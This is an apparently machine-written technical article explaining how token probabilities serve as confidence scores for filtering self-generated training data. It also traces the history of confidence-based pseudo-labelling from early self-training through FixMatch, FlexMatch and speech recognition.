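# Token probabilities as a confidence score for selecting self-generated training data, and what is lost when closed models withhold them

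## How token probabilities become a confidence score

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece, appends it, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because the model has to compute these probabilities to write at all, obtaining them takes no extra computation. On many tasks, answers to which a model gave high probability are right more often than answers to which it gave low probability.

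Self-training means training a model on outputs that it, or an earlier version of it, produced for inputs that come without correct answers. Training on all of these outputs would also reinforce the mistakes, so they need to be filtered, and human checkers are slow and expensive. A confidence score is a single number, computed from the model's predictions, that can be used instead to rank the outputs by how likely they are to be correct. Scores built from token probabilities need no second model and almost no extra computation, but they require access to those probabilities, which some of the companies that run the strongest models withhold.

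### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A token can also be part of a single character. In an example from OpenAI's programming guide *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o produces a blue heart emoji as two tokens, neither of which is printable alone.

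At every position the network computes one number per vocabulary entry, the logit $z_i$, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. A function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Exponentiating makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. The constant $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly. "The probability of a token" can therefore mean its value before or after the temperature and any other sampling filters are applied. By default, vLLM, a program for running models on one's own hardware, returns the values from before these adjustments, but it has a setting to return the values from after them. Scores from two systems may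 not be comparable unless both return the same kind.

A token probability, then, is the probability the model gives to one token, given all the text before it. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens in reply to a prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2}) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the output tokens before it. The equation follows exactly from the chain rule of probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the probability it gives is the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. Other signals, such as a stated "I am 80% sure", require someone to elicit or interpret them.

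Long products of numbers below 1 soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs use the natural logarithm of each token probability, called the logprob. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and a probability of 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69. Adding logprobs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In the emoji example, GPT-4o's full reply had 14 tokens, and their summed logprobs corresponded to a joint probability of 72.19%. The second half of the emoji had a probability of practically 100% because the first half had already determined what followed.

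### The common scores

Take an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. There are several ways to reduce them to one number, writing $p_t$ for the probability of the token at position $t$:

| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Summed logprob | $\sum_t \ln p_t$ | −1.02, a product of 0.36 |
| Mean logprob | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t$ | −0.34, a geometric mean of about 0.71 |
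| Perplexity | $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t\right)$ | 1.41 |
| Lowest token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.5 |
| Mean entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | depends on the rest of the vocabulary |

The summed logprob is the log of the probability that the model, sampling at temperature 1, would write exactly this text. It can only fall as the text gets longer, which puts long outputs at a disadvantage. The mean logprob corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. Exponentiating the mean gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which stays between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) adopts this as a standard score, partly because it is easy to interpret.

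Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, so it ranks outputs in the same order, but low values mean high confidence. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) interprets it as the average number of real choices the model had at each token. A model certain of every token has a perplexity of 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size.

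Taking the lowest token probability makes sense when an answer depends on one token, such as a digit in a date, and the rest is filler that would dilute an average. But the least probable token may not be the one that matters. In the blue-heart reply, it was a colon followed by two line breaks, at 89.3%. Bouchard and Chauhan found this score excellent on NQ-Open, which contains short factual questions, and rather poor on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

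Entropy differs from the other scores in using the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens the model did not write:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Consider the last token of the example, at 0.5. If one rival token holds the other half of the probability, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty rivals hold 0.01 each, it is 2.65. Every other score in the table treats those two situations as identical. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) lists the average, the maximum and the sum of these entropies as separate scores for an output.

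All of these numbers measure how the model distributed its probability, which does not always reflect uncertainty about facts. When OpenAI had GPT-4o-mini complete "My least favorite TV show", the model gave "is" and "My" a probability of 49.25% each. The uncertainty was about format, namely whether to continue the sentence or repeat it from the start. High probabilities can also mislead. OpenAI gave GPT-4o an article about Ada Lovelace and asked whether it contained enough information to answer two questions that it covered only in part. The model answered "False" for one and "True" for the other, each with a probability above 99%.

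### The self-training loop

Self-training began with classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, set out the procedure for that case. In terms that also fit a language model, it runs like this:

1. Generate an output for each unlabelled input. For a classifier this is a category, and the literature uses the word pseudo-label for a prediction that later steps treat as if it were a correct label.
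2. Score each output.
3. Keep the part with the highest scores.
4. Train the model on what remains, usually together with whatever correctly labelled data exists.
5. Repeat with the new model.

Step 3, selecting which pseudo-labels to keep, matters most. Amini and colleagues explain that if a classifier pseudo-labelled everything in the first round and trained on all of it, the result would perform just like the original classifier. The new labels would only repeat what that classifier already predicted. The usual selection rules are a fixed threshold, such as keeping everything above 0.9, and a fixed proportion, such as keeping the top 20%. Mistakes that get past either rule become training data, and the next model may repeat them with more confidence.

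Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct. A filter that keeps 70% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones leaves 420 correct and 80 wrong, raising accuracy from 60% to 84%. Choosing 500 outputs at random would leave about 300 correct and 200 wrong, so accuracy would stay at about 60%.

The starting set has 1.5 correct outputs for every wrong one. The filter keeps 70% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones, which multiplies those odds by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, giving odds of 5.25 to 1. The accuracy of the selected set therefore depends only on the starting odds and the ratio of the two keep rates. On a harder task, where 200 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, the same filter keeps 140 correct outputs and 160 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 20% to about 47%, but more than half of the selected outputs are still wrong.

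Bouchard and Chauhan measured a gain of this kind on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, using Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model now several generations old. The model got 70% of the problems right overall, and 85% of its answers with a token-probability score above 0.6 were right. The change in odds means that correct answers were about 2.4 times as likely to pass the filter as wrong ones. The experiment did not include training on the filtered answers, so it measures only step 3.

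### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two different measures of how good a confidence score is. A score is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are right. It discriminates well if it ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, even if its values are not accurate probabilities.

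A score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a score that assigns 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for selecting answers. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a score that separates right from wrong perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of its values exceeds 0.001.

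The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the outputs into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of outputs in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of outputs. For example, the 1,000 outputs above could be split into two bins, the kept half and the dropped half. If the kept half has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 84%, and the dropped half has 0.50 and 36%, the gaps are 0.06 and 0.14, and the ECE is 0.10. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize the measure partly because the result changes somewhat with the choice of bins.

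For discrimination, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the meaning is simpler than the name:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the score, $x^+$ a random correct output and $x^-$ a random wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bettor wins. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. If the score in the running example took only two values, high for the kept outputs and low for the rest, a correct output would beat a wrong one 56% of the time and tie with it 38% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, the AUROC is 0.75.

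That value is typical of published results on factual questions, where Yona and colleagues found most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Such losses are a serious problem for someone who wants an answer to each question, but less so for self-training, because a developer can generate more outputs to replace the discarded ones. The replacements will differ somewhat, however, because a strict filter removes the correct answers to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. This shifts the training set towards what the model already does readily.

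An AUROC of 0.70 is not guaranteed either. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 scores on four tasks with three small, older open models, and often found only a weak link between a score and unsupported statements. On one task, which checked whether responses stuck to a supplied document, the best signal for Llama-2-13B was the length of the response, with an AUROC of 0.75.

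Whether a self-training loop needs calibrated confidence scores depends on its selection rule. A rule that keeps the top half uses only the order of the scores, so it would select the same outputs if every score were halved. Keeping everything above 0.8 relies on the scores' actual values, and if outputs with a score of 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, far more errors get through than the designer intended. A developer can correct for this by tuning the threshold on a sample with known answers, but each round of training changes the model, and Amini and colleagues warn that the best threshold may change with it. The top-half rule also has a weakness, because it keeps half of a batch even when nearly all of it is wrong.

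Temperature scaling is a well-known way to correct a classifier's calibration without changing its accuracy. It adjusts $\tau$ in the softmax after training until the classifier's confidence matches how often it is correct. Accuracy stays the same because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which of them is largest. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest of the available remedies and often the most effective.

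Developers often sample many answers to the same question from a language model and want to select the best one. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes scores that are well calibrated overall but struggle to tell right from wrong answers to a single question. A score can also achieve a high AUROC across a whole test set by ranking easy questions above hard ones, yet may be no help in choosing among eight attempts at one problem. It is therefore useful to measure discrimination on the comparison the filter will make.

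### Levels of access

Outsiders can compute only the scores for which the model's owner exposes the necessary data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes white-box access, which covers the full system; grey-box access, which covers a limited part of the internals, such as logprobs; and black-box access, which covers only prompts and outputs. But Agnimo and colleagues, like Bouchard and Chauhan, call any method that needs token probabilities "white-box", even when an API (the interface through which outside programs query a model) could supply them.

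The full weights make it possible to compute every score in the table, including entropy over the entire vocabulary, and to score existing text. Agnimo and colleagues needed token probabilities for responses that human annotators had already marked for errors, but the dataset did not include these probabilities. They ran each response back through the model that had generated it and recorded the probability of every token.

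An API that returns only some logprobs limits which scores can be computed exactly. OpenAI's guide describes a setting that returns the logprob of each generated token, plus those of a few of the most likely alternatives at each position. That is enough to compute the sum, mean, perplexity and minimum. Entropy can only be approximated from the listed tokens, and the software package *UQLM* (2025) includes a "top-K" version of it for such cases.

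None of these scores can be computed from text alone. The remaining options are to ask the model how sure it is or to sample several answers and see whether they agree. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that repeated sampling is less efficient than reading probabilities from a single pass. Bouchard and Chauhan's access to GPT-3.5 did not include token probabilities, so for that model they used only text-based methods, including checking agreement with 15 extra responses to every question.

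## Choosing pseudo-labels by classifier confidence, 1965 to 2021

A classifier gives a probability to each of its categories, and the people who train it can read all of them. Its usual confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, so answer length and model access aren't problems. Researchers worked out how to filter pseudo-labels in this simpler case, mostly with images, as part of semi-supervised learning, which means training on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones.

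### From self-training to entropy minimization

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) traces self-training to Scudder's 1965 paper on the error probability of adaptive pattern-recognition machines and McLachlan's 1975 paper on iterative reclassification.

In 1995 David Yarowsky, at the University of Pennsylvania, used the idea to work out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a given sentence. His algorithm relied on the tendency of English words to keep one meaning throughout a document and to have the same meaning whenever they appear beside the same words. If "river" next to "bank" settles the meaning once, other uses of "bank" in that document probably share it, and the words around them become clues for other documents. Repeating this on unannotated text gave accuracy above 96%, close to that of methods that needed hand-labelled examples.

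These regularities added information that the classifier's own predictions did not contain. A classifier that retrains on all of its own labels only learns to reproduce them, so every successful method needs some outside information. Later researchers looked for it in the distribution of the data points.

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, built a preference for confident predictions into the training objective. The classifier maximizes

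$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} \ln p(y_m \mid x_m) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{m=1}^{n'} H(x'_m)$$

The first sum runs over the $n$ labelled examples and rewards correct predictions. The second runs over the $n'$ unlabelled examples and penalizes $H$, the entropy of the class probabilities, which is lowest when one class has all the probability. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unlabelled examples. Researchers later used the same entropy, without the labelled term, as a training reward for language models.

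This formula contains no pseudo-label, but its entropy term acts as a kind of filter, because an example on which the classifier is undecided has almost no influence. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the leading one, the term pushes the two logits apart with a strength of $p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$, about 0.22 at 0.8 and about 0.05 at 0.99.

Grandvalet and Bengio found that weighting the unlabelled data gave some protection when their assumptions about it were wrong. In a working-paper version, they also tested unlabelled examples that carried no useful information. The resulting solution made no use of these examples and performed as well as ordinary supervised training.

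### Pseudo-Label

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, proposed something simpler still. The pseudo-label of each unlabelled example is its most probable class, which the program chooses afresh after every update of the network's weights. The loss to minimize is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(y_m, f(x_m)\bigr) + \alpha(t)\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{m=1}^{n'} \ell\bigl(\hat y_m, f(x'_m)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $\hat y_m$ the pseudo-label, and $\ell$ the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the target class falls. In Lee's basic set-up, the weight $\alpha(t)$ stayed at zero for the first 100 passes through the data, then rose steadily to 3 at pass 600. Early pseudo-labels are often wrong, and weighting them too heavily disrupts even what the network learns from the real labels.

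Lee called the method equivalent in effect to entropy minimization because both drive the network towards certainty on unlabelled data, but they do so differently. In the two-class case, a pseudo-label pushes the logits apart with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. This strength is close to 0.5 for an undecided example and only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so without a filter the least reliable labels have the strongest effect.

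Even so, pseudo-labelling reduced the error rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 600 labelled digits the error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%, and with 100 it fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. Pre-training the network on unlabelled digits reduced the error further, to 4.01% with 600 labels and 10.49% with 100. The benefit shrank as the number of labels grew, and with 3,000 labels, pseudo-labelling alone reduced the error only from 3.72% to 2.80%.

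Lee's formula has no confidence threshold, although other researchers had already used one. Sohn and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on object detection as an example. Later accounts of Lee's method include a threshold. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), a pseudo-label counts only if its probability exceeds a preset value, so training lowers the entropy only of predictions that were already fairly certain.

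### The cluster assumption

Entropy minimization and Pseudo-Label both rest on the cluster assumption, that the boundary between two classes should run through a region with few data points. In a linear classifier, the gap between the logits grows in proportion to a point's distance from the boundary, so the classifier is more confident about points farther away. A classifier trained on few labels will misplace its boundary and misclassify the points between that boundary and the correct one. If the misplacement is small, those points lie close to the classifier's boundary, so its confidence in them is low.

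Suppose the data are points on a line. Class A clusters around 0 and class B around 6, in equal numbers and each with a standard deviation of 1, so the best boundary is 3. A few unlucky labels put the first boundary at 4.5. The classifier then mislabels about 3.3% of the points, nearly all of them B points between 3 and 4.5. Discarding everything within 1.5 of the boundary leaves three quarters of the points, with fewer than one wrong label in a thousand. If the next classifier puts its boundary midway between the averages of the two remaining groups, the boundary moves to about 3.4 and the error falls to about 0.25%. Another round moves the boundary to about 3.1.

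This can fail when the classes overlap. If class B were centred on 2, even the best boundary would misclassify 16% of the points, and the only sparse regions would lie outside both clusters. A strong enough entropy penalty could then move the boundary into one of those regions and put nearly every point in one class.

A different failure occurs if class B has a second, smaller cluster at −6 with no labelled examples. The classifier then assigns those points to A with higher confidence than it gives most genuine A points, because they lie further from the boundary. Raising the confidence threshold would remove most of the genuine A points before it removed the mislabelled ones.

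The unlabelled data may also contain examples that belong to none of the classes, as does STL-10, a photograph set that Sohn and colleagues used. A softmax classifier still has to divide a total probability of 1 among its classes for these examples.

### FixMatch

FixMatch combined a strict threshold with a second idea, consistency regularization: a network should give similar predictions for slightly different versions of the same picture. Each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones, and treats each unlabelled image as follows:

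1. Distort the image weakly, by shifting it up to 12.5% and, half the time, flipping it left to right.
2. Compute the class probabilities for this copy. If the largest is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing at this step.
3. Distort the same image strongly, with changes such as rotation, altered colours and contrast, and a blanked-out patch.
4. Train the network to predict the pseudo-label from the strongly distorted copy.

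The full loss is $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, where $\ell_s$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled images, $\lambda_u$ is 1 in most of the experiments, and

$$\ell_u = -\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\max_c p(c \mid \mathrm{weak}(u_b)) \ge \kappa\bigr]\;\ln p\bigl(\hat y_b \mid \mathrm{strong}(u_b)\bigr)$$

The bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. Here $c$ runs over the classes, $\kappa$ is the threshold of 0.95, $\mu B$ is the number of unlabelled images in the batch, and $\hat y_b$ is the most probable class for the weakly distorted copy of image $u_b$. Because the sum is divided by all 448 images, including those that fall below the threshold, the unlabelled term is small early in training, when few predictions reach 0.95. It grows as the network becomes more certain, which made Lee's schedule for $\alpha(t)$ unnecessary.

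Sohn and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They averaged over five different choices of labelled images:

| Method | Error with 40 labels | Error with 250 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only, strongly distorted | 64.53% | 41.92% |
| Pseudo-labelling with a threshold | not reported | 49.78% |
| ReMixMatch, a more complex earlier method | 19.10% | 5.44% |
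| FixMatch | 11.39% | 5.07% |

Results were unstable with 40 labels, or four per class. Five runs on the same 40 images, each from a different random start, gave errors from 5.46% to 13.32%. Results varied much less with 250 labels.

A threshold achieved little on its own. In the second row, thresholded pseudo-labelling did worse than training on the labelled images only, although that baseline had the advantage of strong distortion. When Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on weakly distorted copies in step 4, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, barely above chance. Strong distortion gives the network something new to learn, because it has to recognize in a distorted picture what it recognized easily in a clean one.

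The threshold did help once the distortions were in place. Sohn and colleagues varied it on one set of 250 labels and recorded the state of the filter at the end of training:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images that pass | Wrong labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

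A stricter filter always gave cleaner labels, but the test error stopped falling above a threshold of 0.95. With a single set of labels, the gap between 4.84% and 5.05% is too small to show that 0.95 is best, and Sohn and colleagues used 0.7 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with more classes. Nearly every image passed the 0.95 threshold by the end of training, so the filter excluded images mainly earlier, when the network's confidence was lower.

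FixMatch's accuracy also depended heavily on the starting labels. With only one labelled image per class, it reached a median accuracy of 78% when those images were highly typical of their classes. When the images were outliers, its accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) lists confidence and uncertainty as the common rules for selecting pseudo-labels, and criticizes pseudo-labelling research in general for overlooking the quality of the labelled data.

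### A different threshold for each class

A uniform threshold of 0.95 admits many examples of easy classes and few of hard ones, so the hard classes get less training just where they need more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lowered the threshold for classes on which the network was behind. Measuring each class's accuracy would have required extra labelled data, so they used a count instead. Let $\sigma_t(c)$ be the number of unlabelled examples that the network, at training step $t$, assigns to class $c$ with a confidence above 0.95. The threshold for that class is then

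$$\kappa_t(c) = \frac{\beta_t(c)}{2-\beta_t(c)} \times 0.95, \qquad \beta_t(c) = \frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max_{c'} \sigma_t(c')}$$

The class with the highest count keeps the full 0.95. A class with half that count has $\beta = 0.5$ and a threshold of about 0.32. At the start of training, the number of examples not yet used replaces the highest count as the denominator for as long as it is larger, so all thresholds begin near zero and rise gradually. This gives up some label quality for more coverage, the opposite of FixMatch's choice.

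FlexMatch lowered the error on hard tasks with few labels. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error fell from FixMatch's 46.42% to 39.94%. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, it fell from 7.47% to 4.97%, close to the 4.62% of a network trained on all the labels. These CIFAR-10 figures are lower than those in *FixMatch* partly because Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest error at any point in training, which requires test labels to identify and makes every method look better.

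The adaptive thresholds gave no gain on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, where FixMatch already did well. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they raised the error from 3.81% to 8.19% with 40 labels and from 1.96% to 6.72% with 1,000 labels. A likely cause is that some digits are more common than others in house numbers. The count $\sigma_t(c)$ is a good measure of progress only if the classes are of similar size. A rare digit has a low count even if the network recognizes it well, so its threshold drops unnecessarily.

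### Overconfident networks

All of these thresholds rely on the network's probabilities being roughly accurate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had already reported in 2017 that neural networks of the mid-2000s were usually well calibrated but that newer, more accurate ones were not. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 4.85% for a five-layer network of an old design and 16.53% for a 110-layer network, whose average confidence was far above its accuracy.

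The paper links the problem to greater depth and width, to batch normalization, which stabilizes training, and to weaker penalties on large weights. It doesn't claim that these are the causes, but it does describe a mechanism. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its cross-entropy by raising the probabilities of those correct answers towards 1. The higher confidence carries over to new examples, on which the network makes more mistakes. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

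Temperature scaling, the paper's preferred remedy, chooses the softmax temperature $\tau$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct answers in a held-out labelled set. For two classes whose logits differ by 4, the confidence is 98% at $\tau = 1$ and 88% at $\tau = 2$. Adjusting $\tau$ alone reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%, and on the image tasks it beat more flexible corrections overall.

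Temperature scaling is less useful for choosing pseudo-labels. With two classes, dividing the logits by $\tau$ leaves all examples in the same order of confidence, so a wrong label that ranked above a right one stays above it, and recalibrating has the same effect on the filter as moving the threshold. With more classes the order can change somewhat, but the procedure is not designed to improve it. Fitting $\tau$ also requires labelled examples from the same distribution as the data to be filtered, and pseudo-labels are used because labels are scarce.

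### Confirmation bias

Overconfidence does more damage when a model trains repeatedly on its own labels, because each round of training on a wrong label makes the error harder to undo. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses the term confirmation bias for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels.

They demonstrated it on 1,000 points forming two interlocking crescents, with four labelled points in each. A clear gap separates the crescents, so the cluster assumption holds. Plain pseudo-labelling still ended with a straight boundary that did not follow the crescents. The method can therefore fail even when the cluster assumption holds, if the first classifier starts too far from the right answer.

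On CIFAR-10, Arazo and colleagues trained a network on its own full probability distributions for all unlabelled images, with no confidence filter. The network became much more certain about the images it got wrong as training went on. With 500 labels, this method had an error of 52.44%. A network trained on 500 labels alone, with some extra augmentation, had an error of about 44%, so the pseudo-labels had probably increased the error.

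Two changes reduced the bias. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. The second puts at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, where random sampling would include about one.

| Method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
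| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

The regular supply of correct labels mattered most when labels were scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) later found that confirmation bias in FlexMatch also grew worse with fewer labels, and that extra pseudo-labels from another source helped more when they were added early. Results also depended on the network's design. With 500 labels, the combination that gave Arazo and colleagues an error of 13.68% on one network gave 29.50% on another, until they added more regularization.

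### Uncertainty as a second filter

*In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) attributed the method's weak results to confident errors from badly calibrated networks. Rizve and colleagues added a second test rather than trying to correct the probabilities. They ran each image through the network ten times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class varied. A pseudo-label needed a probability of at least 0.7 and a standard deviation of at most 0.05. An image with a probability of 0.9 would therefore still be rejected if the ten values varied too much.

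If a class had a very low and very stable probability, the method recorded a negative label, "not this class", so that an image with no clear positive label could still be used for training. After each round, Rizve and colleagues relabelled all the data and trained a new network from scratch, which kept the old network's errors from carrying over in its weights. Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues also credit restarting the network for much of their success in *Curriculum Labeling* (2021).

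The second test selected labels that were much more accurate than those chosen by confidence alone, and the lower the variation among the selected predictions, the better calibrated they were. On CIFAR-10, the error was 8.18% with 1,000 labels and 6.39% with 4,000. However, Arazo and colleagues had reported 6.85% and 5.97% in the final version of their paper, using the same type of network and no selection. The experiments differ in other respects, but they provide no evidence that better filtering helped more than better training on unfiltered labels.

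### When self-training provably corrects errors

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that a network can end up more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learned from. Their main condition is named expansion. Two examples are neighbours if small changes or data augmentation can turn both into the same input. A class $i$ with data distribution $P_i$ satisfies $(a, c)$-expansion if, for every set $V$ with $P_i(V) \le a$,

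$$P_i\bigl(\mathcal{N}(V)\bigr) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set of all neighbours of points in $V$, including $V$ itself. In words, every small group of examples has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times its own size. A second condition, separation, says that neighbours almost never belong to different classes. At most a fraction $\mu$ of examples may violate it.

The new classifier is trained to agree with the pseudo-labels and to give neighbours the same answer. If it repeats a set of the old errors, it must also give the wrong answer for the neighbours of those examples to stay consistent. By expansion there are many such neighbours, and most of them have correct pseudo-labels. Repeating a set of errors above a certain size therefore means disagreeing with more pseudo-labels than correcting it would.

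The proof requires the pseudo-labels to be wrong for less than a third of every class, and an expansion factor above 3 for sets up to the size of those errors. The error of the best classifier under this objective then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{pseudo}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $c$ is the expansion factor or the reciprocal of the worst class's error rate, whichever is smaller. If 10% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong and the expansion factor is 6, the new error is at most 4%, plus $2.4\mu$. At $c = 3$ the first factor equals 1, and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

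This theory explains why strong distortion matters in FixMatch, since stronger augmentation gives each example more neighbours, which raises $c$. It also explains the failure with the overlooked cluster at −6, which has almost no neighbours outside itself, so no correctly labelled examples can outweigh its wrong labels.

Nobody can check the expansion condition directly on a finite training set, because the examples lie too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues looked for evidence of it in images from a generator, which can produce as many intermediate examples as needed, and showed misclassified images with correctly classified neighbours close by.

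In the theorem, the classifier learns from every pseudo-label regardless of confidence, and consistency between neighbours corrects the errors. An earlier analysis by Balcan, Blum and Yang in 2005 relied on confidence, but had to assume that every confident pseudo-label was correct. The experiments also suggest that consistency matters more, since a confidence threshold improved FixMatch but could not replace its image distortions. Self-training for language models adopted the filtering loop and confidence threshold from this work, along with the risk of confirmation bias, but rotating or recolouring a photograph has no equally easy counterpart for written answers.

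## Scoring whole sequences in speech, translation and dialogue, 1998 to 2022

A speech recognizer or a translation system produces a sequence of words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ possible outputs of 20 tokens, so even a very good output usually has a small probability. The confidence score has to be computed from the probabilities of the output's parts, because there is no single class probability to compare with a threshold. An output can also be partly right, with one wrong word out of twenty.

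### Word confidence in speech recognition

In the late 1990s, speech recordings were cheap but transcripts were expensive, because people had to type them. In 1998 Kemp and Waibel, in *Unsupervised Training of a Speech Recognizer Using TV Broadcasts*, trained a recognizer on two hours of transcribed German television news and used it to transcribe ten more programmes. Adapting the recognizer to all of these automatic transcripts raised its word error rate by 1.8 percentage points. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript.

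They therefore scored each word. The recognizer stored the word sequences it had considered in a graph called a lattice. A word's confidence was the share of the lattice's probability on paths through that word. A threshold of 0.5 kept 89% of the correct words, and 82% of the words it kept were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.9 made 90% of the kept words correct, but kept only 57% of the correct words.

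Kemp and Waibel reduced the error rate from 32.2% to 30.4% by training on the words that scored at least 0.5 and enlarging the model. When they started from only 30 minutes of transcripts, the error rate fell from 36.9% to 34.8%, a third of the improvement they got from correct transcripts of the same recordings.

With more recordings, Kemp and Waibel, in *Unsupervised Training of a Speech Recognizer*, later compared four thresholds on the noisier parts of the broadcasts:

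| Confidence threshold | Word error rate | Speech kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 29.15% | 32 hours |
| 0.2 | 28.65% | 30 hours |
| 0.5 | 27.30% | 26 hours |
| 0.9 | 28.25% | 19 hours |

They attributed the rise at 0.9 to the strictness of the filter. The words that pass it are ones the recognizer already models well, so training on them adds little.

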